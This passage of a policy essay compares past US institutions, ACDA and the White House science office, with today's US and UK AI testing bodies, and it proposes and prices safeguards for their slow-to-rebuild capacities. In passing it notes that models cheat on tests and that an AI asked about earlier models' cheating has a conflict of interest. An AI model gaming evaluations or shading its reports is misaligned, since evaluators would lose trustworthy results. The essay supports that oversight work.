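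Keeny's version is easier to accept because ACDA had help. In 1965 a committee that Johnson had appointed, led by the former Pentagon official Roswell Gilpatric, also urged the president to do more to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The next year the Senate voted 84–0 to support efforts to negotiate an agreement. Secretary of State Dean Rusk supported ACDA's role even though his department opposed the agency's proposal. ACDA kept the treaty under discussion and led the American side in the negotiations, but it probably could not have succeeded if the president and secretary of state had been hostile.

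The 1993 decision on nuclear testing is better evidence, because it shows how a separate seat can work. Congress had imposed a pause in testing the year before, and the Clinton administration had to decide whether to extend it. Graham, then ACDA's acting director, says that for a long time only the agency wanted to. He used his right to a separate vote twice in the Council's discussions. The Federation of American Scientists lists Clinton's directive on the moratorium under 3 July 1993, and the pause continued.

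Wulf described a related argument over a permanent test ban. Early on, State chose a compromise that would allow a limited number of small tests each year, while ACDA wanted none at all. ACDA could not make the other departments agree, but it kept its proposal under discussion until the Department of Energy had filled enough of its senior posts to take part properly. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary came to support the proposal, and it eventually became American policy. Wulf thinks that without an independent agency, the option would have disappeared before O'Leary was ready to consider it.

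ACDA was very weak at the time, with only an acting director and State trying to absorb it. That makes the case more persuasive, since the agency's right to attend and disagree seems to have mattered even when it had little else. Still, Congress had already stopped the tests and O'Leary took advice from many people, so Clinton might have reached the same decisions anyway. Graham and Wulf were also describing their own agency's success.

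In another case, ACDA's advice made no difference for years. American law allowed military sales to Pakistan only if the president certified annually that Pakistan had no nuclear weapon. During the war in Afghanistan, State and the Pentagon recommended certification each year and ACDA recommended against it. According to Graham, by then Pakistan had at least the parts of a weapon, which it could assemble quickly. President George H. W. Bush took ACDA's advice only when the war ended. The end of the war probably explains his decision better than ACDA's persistence does, but ACDA had at least ensured that presidents saw the case against certification.

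Access did not guarantee influence either. Gerard Smith, who ran ACDA from 1969 to 1973, had 46 private meetings with President Nixon, about one a month, according to White House logs that Graham checked. Yet Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, took over the final stage of Smith's negotiations on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. Halsted writes in *Arms Proliferation Grows, But Where Are Controls?* that Kissinger also rejected ACDA's advice to limit missiles with several warheads, and later admitted this was a mistake. More formal rights would probably not have helped Smith. Krepon notes that Secretary of State William Rogers, who had a seat on the Council by law, did not know about Kissinger's secret talks either.

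### Can a buried voice return?

Graham argues that a later president can revive a neglected agency, as Fred Iklé's recovery of ACDA showed, but may find nothing left to revive if the agency has been merged into a department. His long career at ACDA gave him reason to want the agency back, but his argument deserves a proper test.

ACDA's later history partly supports him. After difficult years under Reagan, the agency became steadier under two directors in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It then worked on the chemical weapons treaty, the extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the test ban. An arms control office within a department might not have recovered so well.

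But a separate agency could lose its place in policy debates. The Stimson Center found in 1992 that the most influential advisers worked elsewhere. The State Department's inspector general agreed that ACDA had lost influence, and found no consensus among hundreds of experts on whether a separate agency still had a role. Keeny wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Not with a bang but a whimper* that the Clinton administration had left ACDA's senior posts empty and excluded it from important meetings. Even Wulf and colleagues, who regretted ACDA's loss, admitted that its right to oppose the secretary of state before the president could be "more theoretical than real".

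The Heritage Foundation went further and argued that the country no longer needed a separate agency. It said that the treaties already signed would take decades to carry out, and that the few negotiations left did not justify spending $61.2 million a year (Tierney (1995), in *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*). John Tierney, who had worked at ACDA for 12 years, also thought it wrong to give an agency the job of promoting arms control, which was only one way of protecting the country.

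Tierney underestimated how much negotiating was left. Countries agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty three months later and finished negotiating the test ban the following year. The objection to advocacy is stronger, since an agency that exists to promote arms control will tend to recommend it. Graham replied that arms control need not always win, but that the president should always have it as an option. Tierney seems to have seen some value in independence too, because he proposed two bipartisan commissions, staffed partly by ACDA's experts, to advise on verification and proliferation.

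Graham also admits that the director's effectiveness "always depended on personalities and personal relationships". Semmel argued similarly at the hearing that an under secretary who clearly has the Secretary's confidence will carry weight in meetings without a separate vote. Wulf accepted that personalities matter but thought this was a reason to have a sound structure as well, because they change.

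The New START talks, which opened less than a year after Graham testified, suggest that a department's arms control work can recover when a president makes it a priority. But Graham was worried about cases in which someone has to tell the president that the Secretary of State is wrong. The talks don't fully address that concern because the White House and the State Department both wanted the treaty.

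If a president did want a new agency, it could gain standing quickly. In 1961 Congress took just over three months to pass the bill that created ACDA. The Kennedy administration reassured sceptics by involving well-known Republicans, and the first director, William Foster, had been deputy secretary of defence. Within two years ACDA had contributed to a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except underground ones. At first the agency relied on Foster's reputation and Kennedy's interest because it had no record. A new agency could do the same, but it might lose much of that standing when its director left.

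Former officials disagree about whether to try to rebuild this seat. At a 2021 discussion reported by The GW Hatchet, the law professor David Koplow wanted a new agency to make sure arms control was part of every debate. James Goodby, who said he had led the group that designed the merger, preferred a research body staffed by scientists. Robert Gallucci, a former ambassador, worried that a body that did research but seldom made policy would weaken the debate. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START, preferred to give the State Department more technical expertise.

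### The White House science office

The White House science office regained its seat in policy debates much faster than ACDA's supporters have regained theirs. President Kennedy set up the Office of Science and Technology in 1962 to support his science adviser. Nixon abolished it in mid-1973, saying he wanted a smaller White House staff. Many scientists suspected another motive, because members of his outside science committee, which also ended that year, had publicly opposed his plans for a supersonic airliner and missile defences.

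Some of the office's work continued elsewhere. Guyford Stever became science adviser while running the National Science Foundation, the main government funder of basic research. But he worked outside the White House, and his advisory role did not cover defence.

On 11 May 1976 President Ford signed a law creating the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Stever became its first director that August. The decision had taken almost three years, but filling the top post took only three months. Stever had been doing a reduced version of the job since 1973, so the new office started with an experienced director. Ford also wanted to bring the science office back, whereas no president since 1999 has tried to restore ACDA.

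The outside committee took much longer to return. Later presidents tried weaker substitutes, but a committee reporting directly to the president did not return until 1990, 17 years after Nixon abolished the old one.

The 1976 law has kept the office open, but it has not guaranteed the director a place in major decisions. Bush sent his 2001 directive to the director and many other officials, but did not make the director a regular member of the Council or its senior committees. Congress can create a stronger right by naming an official as a member of the Council in law, as it did for the director of the White House pandemic office (*50 U.S.C. § 3021 National Security Council*). But a legal right to attend has no effect while the post is vacant, and President Trump left the science office without a director for almost two years from January 2017.

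## What an AI safety body should protect first

The United States and the United Kingdom each have a government body that tests advanced AI systems for danger. Both bodies still exist, so the two countries can protect the capacities that would take longest to rebuild, though the American body is more fragile.

### The US centre at the end of 2026

The American body is a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under President Trump, and recently the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*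 (2026).

The centre has struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In early November the head of NIST was still acting as director.

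NIST as a whole has also lost more than 700 jobs since 2025, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). In February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described the AI Safety Institute as "gutted" by cuts that NIST was about to make. By May 2026 its successor, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This suggests that either Axios' description was too gloomy or the centre recovered well, though the total may include evaluations from before the cuts.

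In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order on AI (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The centre still published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 17 July, and the full version included scores for several American models (CAISI, 2026). In late November it was asking for public comments on draft guidance. But in August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its safety results.

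That same month, the Commerce Department revised its scientific integrity policy to remove promises not to suppress, delay or alter data, according to a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The policy covers the department's agencies, including NIST. The letter is mainly about the census and gives no example of anyone altering an AI test result, but the centre now has less protection if someone tries.

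Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had recently been drawn into reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will politicise its findings, while others expect it to bring more prominence and perhaps more money, and both could happen. The arrangement is weaker than PDD-65, the directive that gave arms control officials a formal route to the president, because it is informal and can end without anyone cancelling it. The White House has also set up an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, with 120 days to report on risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

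### The bill to put the centre into law

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would give the centre its own legal basis and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, also co-sponsors the new version of OTA. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to approve the money each year.

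Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's many duties and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also proposed removing the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, and withdrew that too. Congress should revisit the proposal to remove the cap. It can raise a budget in one vote, but if the law limited hiring, the centre could not use the extra money to replace experienced evaluators quickly.

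A law alone would not keep the centre working. OTA closed even though its statute is still in force. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it has no separate legal existence either. The Associated Press comparison implies a budget of about $80 million a year. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million ($161 million) for it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is about two years of funding at that rate.

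| | US centre | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About $80 million, before the new money |
| Legal basis | A bill in Congress | Part of a ministry |
| Leadership | An acting director since July 2026 | Two directors |
| Testing | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 models by December 2025 |
| Published trends | General and cyber abilities of American and Chinese models | Cyber, biology and chemistry, autonomy, safeguards and influence on people |

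The testing figures are not directly comparable, because one model can have several evaluations.

Britain's AI Security Institute has also changed leaders. Adam Beaumont was its director when he wrote *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), but by November 2026 Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell held that title. Some institutional memory remained, though, since Burnikell and the new vice-chair, Jade Leung, had both contributed to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

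The AI Security Institute had kept most of its results within government and the AI companies until it published that report, which brings together two years of tests. It has since published more. It found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, match the cyber abilities of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Similarly, the US centre judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable at cyber tasks as a closed American model released four months earlier.

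This agreement is useful because two governments measured the same thing. If one stopped publishing or changed its figures, researchers could still check the other's.

The institute also has better access to political leaders. Leung advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). On 30 November 2026 the prime minister's office published a letter to the prime minister from the institute's two directors. But Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The institute relies on companies for access to their models, and they may not welcome a tester that campaigns to regulate them.

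### The slow capacities in AI testing

For an AI safety body, institutional memory is mostly knowledge of how past tests went wrong. For example, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored 5 to 10 per cent lower in mathematics without a prompt its developer supplied. CAISI also tends to get lower scores than other testers on a well-known programming test, probably because it uses different instructions and spending limits. A new evaluator who did not know this could easily mistake a change of settings for a change in the model.

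Models can also cheat on tests, a problem the centre has covered on its research blog. An evaluator who has caught a model cheating knows where to look next time. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and people tend not to write down the tests they abandoned.

The cleared specialists can judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its 2026 agreements with developers also allow classified testing, and it can call on evaluators from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. Those evaluators would keep their jobs if the centre closed, but somebody else would have to bring them together.

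An AI evaluator can probably learn the job faster than an arms control specialist. New models come out often, so a recruit can get regular practice, while an arms control recruit may have to wait five years for the next treaty review. Hiring and vetting an evaluator would still take most of a year.

An AI safety body's counterparts are AI developers and foreign institutes. In May 2026 the US centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that it can test for capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Developers provide this access voluntarily and could withdraw it.

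The US centre and the UK's AI Security Institute announced agreements with Microsoft on the same day, so the company would still have a government tester if either body closed. The US and the UK also take part in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which connects government AI institutes and has published a list of good testing practices. The network can help its members measure in the same way, but each developer decides who gets access to its models.

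The standing seat would be a right to be heard before a developer releases a model. Neither body has a firm right of this kind. The American agreements allow testing before release, but they are voluntary and give the centre no power to delay it. A seat would at least ensure that a senior official read the results in time to call the company.

### Whether withdrawn models can be retested

An AI safety body's data series is its record of comparable test results, which is unusually easy to interrupt. Evaluators keep replacing tests with harder ones because models improve until they score almost full marks.

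The US centre links the results with item response theory, a method that examiners developed for comparing students. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ (theta) and each task j a difficulty δⱼ (delta). The chance that the model solves the task is

1/(1 + exp(δⱼ − θᵢ))

On the centre's scale, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. Each extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points above the task's difficulty solves it about 91 per cent of the time, and one 800 points above solves it 99 per cent of the time. The centre fitted its overall scale to results from 35 models on 15 sets of tests, including several older ones.

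The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 1,000 points to every ability and every difficulty would change none of the predictions. Suppose a government closes its AI safety body, and a new one later tests new models on new tasks. Because the old and new results share no models or tasks, adding points to every ability and difficulty in only one set would also leave the predictions unchanged. Nobody could tell from the results how much more capable models had become.

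To connect the two groups, the new body has to run either an old test on a new model or a new test on an old model. The first option is easy if the old test survives, but it reveals little once the test is too easy, because a perfect score sets only a lower limit on a model's ability. On one set of mathematics problems, all five models in the centre's comparison scored at least 97 per cent, and one scored 100.

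Running new tests on old models works better, if the models are still available. The centre downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it can retest that model for as long as it keeps the files. It accessed the American models through their developers' cloud services, and once a developer switches one of them off, nobody else can test it.

Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This makes later testing possible, but the promise doesn't cover running the models for a government. The centre may also need the same version it tested before, with the same safeguards switched off, and software that can still run it. A buyer or bankruptcy court might not keep Anthropic's promise.

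The announcement of the 2026 agreements mentions testing models before and after release, but not after withdrawal. A government could ask each developer to keep the tested version of every major model for, say, ten years and run it on request. Running a few old models for a week or two each year should cost a large developer very little.

### Safeguards and their prices

Each slow capacity has a fairly cheap safeguard. The prices below are rough estimates, based on GAO's personnel cost of about $215,000 a post.

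| Capacity | Safeguard | Yearly price | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional memory | Deposited archive | $0.2 million | One archivist, who also interviews people when they leave |
| Cleared specialists | Reserve roster | $0.7 million | Two organisers, and ten days' training a year for 30 people at $1,000 a day |
| Counterparts | Shared hosting of tests | $1.5 million | Three engineers and about $850,000 of computing |
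| Data series | Joint data custody | $0.5 million | One custodian in each country, and storage |
| Standing seat | Statutory reporting duty | $0.2 million | One person to prepare the reports |

All five would cost $3.1 million a year. That is about 4 per cent of the British institute's budget but 31 per cent of the American centre's, so the centre probably has to choose among them.

The archive should hold the test questions, the settings, the models' full answers and notes on what went wrong. A national archive or another institute could keep it. It would have to stay closed for some years, because developers could train their models on published questions. GLM-5.2's developer placed its coding ability between two recent Claude models, but the US centre found it clearly weaker than an older Claude model on a private programming test. Some of the biology questions may need to stay secret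 much longer.

A reserve roster would keep former evaluators trained, with security clearances where possible, and ready to return for a few weeks, much as UNMOVIC's roster did for weapons inspectors. An AI roster has an extra problem because many former evaluators will work for AI companies and shouldn't test their employer's models or its rivals'. Universities and national laboratories would be better places to recruit.

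Shared hosting means two institutes can each run the same tests on their own computers. The United States and Britain have done part of this work, because the American centre runs many of its tests on Inspect, software that the British institute publishes. If one institute closed, the other could keep testing without rebuilding the system, though developers would still have to give the surviving institute access.

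Under joint custody, each institute would hold a complete copy of the other's unclassified results, and neither could delete or alter both copies. This would have been a sensible precaution even before the Commerce Department weakened its policy. Developers would have to agree to the sharing, because the results can reveal weaknesses in their products. Classified results would probably need a separate arrangement.

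A reporting duty would require the body to send its results to named ministers or members of Congress by a fixed date, with a secret section if necessary. A similar duty kept ACDA's arms statistics going long after the agency closed. An annual report would come too late to influence the release of a particular model, so whenever the body has had early access to a model, the law should also require it to send its assessment to a named senior official before release.

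Of the five safeguards, only the reporting duty needs a new law. The directors of the two bodies could begin the archive next month.

### A rule for choosing

A body that can't afford every safeguard can rank them with a simple rule:

priority = (chance of loss × yearly value × years to rebuild) ÷ cost of protection

The chance of loss is the probability that the body loses the capacity in a given year, and the cost is also yearly. The numerator is the expected yearly loss without protection. Dividing it by the cost gives the expected benefit per dollar, assuming the safeguard works perfectly.

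The next table uses the prices above. The other numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured what an evaluator's memory is worth. Readers who disagree with them can substitute their own.

| Capacity | Chance of loss in a year | Yearly value | Years to rebuild | Yearly cost | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional memory | 30% | $4 million | 3 | $0.2 million | 18 |
| Standing seat | 30% | $6 million | 1 | $0.2 million | 9 |
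| Cleared specialists | 20% | $10 million | 3 | $0.7 million | 8.6 |
| Data series | 10% | $8 million | 3 | $0.5 million | 4.8 |
| Counterparts | 10% | $30 million | 2 | $1.5 million | 4 |

The expected loss for institutional memory is 30 per cent of $4 million, times three years, or $3.6 million. Dividing this by $0.2 million gives 18.

Counterparts are the most valuable, because a body without access to models has almost nothing to test. They still rank last because their safeguard is the most expensive and developers have recently been willing to sign agreements. A data series takes about as long to replace as it took to collect, so this one needs only three years, since the British tests began in November 2023. The one-year figure for the standing seat is a compromise, because a president can restore the formal rights in a day but regaining respect takes longer.

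The ranking depends on some of these guesses. An archive can't preserve tacit knowledge, so it might prevent only half the loss of institutional memory. Its priority would then fall from 18 to 9, level with the standing seat and just ahead of the specialists. The overall scale of the values doesn't affect the order, because doubling them all would double every priority.

### Two years or thirty

The order also depends on how soon AI becomes advanced enough that the body's main work has to be done. Suppose a capacity is valuable only before that point and a loss is equally likely at any time until then.

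If advanced AI is two years away, a loss happens after one year on average, which leaves one year in which the loss matters. Losing a capacity that takes three years to rebuild is then no worse than losing one that takes a year, since neither would be back much before advanced AI arrives. Every entry for years to rebuild therefore becomes one.

If advanced AI is thirty years away, the average loss happens after 15 years. By then the data series would be 18 years old and would take 18 years to replace, 15 of them before advanced AI arrives. The other rebuilding times don't change.

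| Capacity | No deadline, loss today | Two years away | Thirty years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional memory | 18 | 6 | 18 |
| Standing seat | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Cleared specialists | 8.6 | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| Data series | 4.8 | 1.6 | 24 |
| Counterparts | 4 | 2 | 4 |

With two years left, an AI safety body should protect its standing seat first and its data series last, but with thirty years left it should protect the data series first. Short timelines might also make some capacities more valuable, especially the seat, because decisions about individual models would matter more, but the table doesn't include this effect.

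Institutional memory ranks first or second in all three columns, so a government that is unsure about timing should probably start with the archive. The archive and the reporting duty together would cost about $0.4 million a year, which even the American centre could afford. If the centre received the $20 million a year in Obernolte's bill, it could pay for all five safeguards with about 16 per cent of its budget.

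### Three objections

Protecting these capacities could entrench a body that deserves to close. ACDA's critics objected to its built-in advocacy, and an AI safety body could likewise exaggerate the danger to protect its budget. The American centre could also understate the danger, because it serves as industry's main contact in the government and its duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Someone who wants a stricter or more independent tester might prefer to replace it.

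Most of the safeguards would make replacement easier, because an archive, a roster and a second copy of the data could all pass to a new body. The standing seat, however, is a legal right that makes one institution harder to remove, so Congress should give it an end date. Obernolte's bill authorises money only until 2032, which would be a natural time to review the seat, because the centre would by then have had several years to show that its advice was worth hearing.

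Others argue that universities, charities and companies can hold the same capacities without a government body. They already do some of the work. Outsiders built four of the nine capability tests that the US centre used on GLM-5.2, and the centre has signed a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined. Outside groups could also store an archive or keep a data series going. SIPRI, for example, has published military spending figures for much longer than most governments stay in office.

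But OpenAI built two of those four tests, and its own models take them. Outside groups can't grant security clearances or require a minister to read their findings. Like the government bodies, they depend on developers for access to models. It would be sensible for outside groups to hold copies of the tests and unclassified results, and for the safety body to keep its cleared specialists and its seat in government.

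The third objection is that AI tools will soon make institutional memory quick to rebuild. UNMOVIC's new staff were still learning the old inspection files after a year, whereas a current AI model could read and index a similar archive within days. If AI cut the time to rebuild this memory from three years to one, its priority with no deadline would drop from 18 to 6, below both the standing seat and the specialists.

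That would happen only if an archive had preserved the files. When files take little effort to read, a good archive is more useful, and recording failed tests and interviewing departing staff are more worthwhile. The tools could not recover what nobody wrote down. Asking an AI model to explain how earlier models cheated also creates a conflict of interest, particularly if the same company made them. A new evaluator should check the important parts of the model's answer against the original records, ideally with the help of someone who was there.
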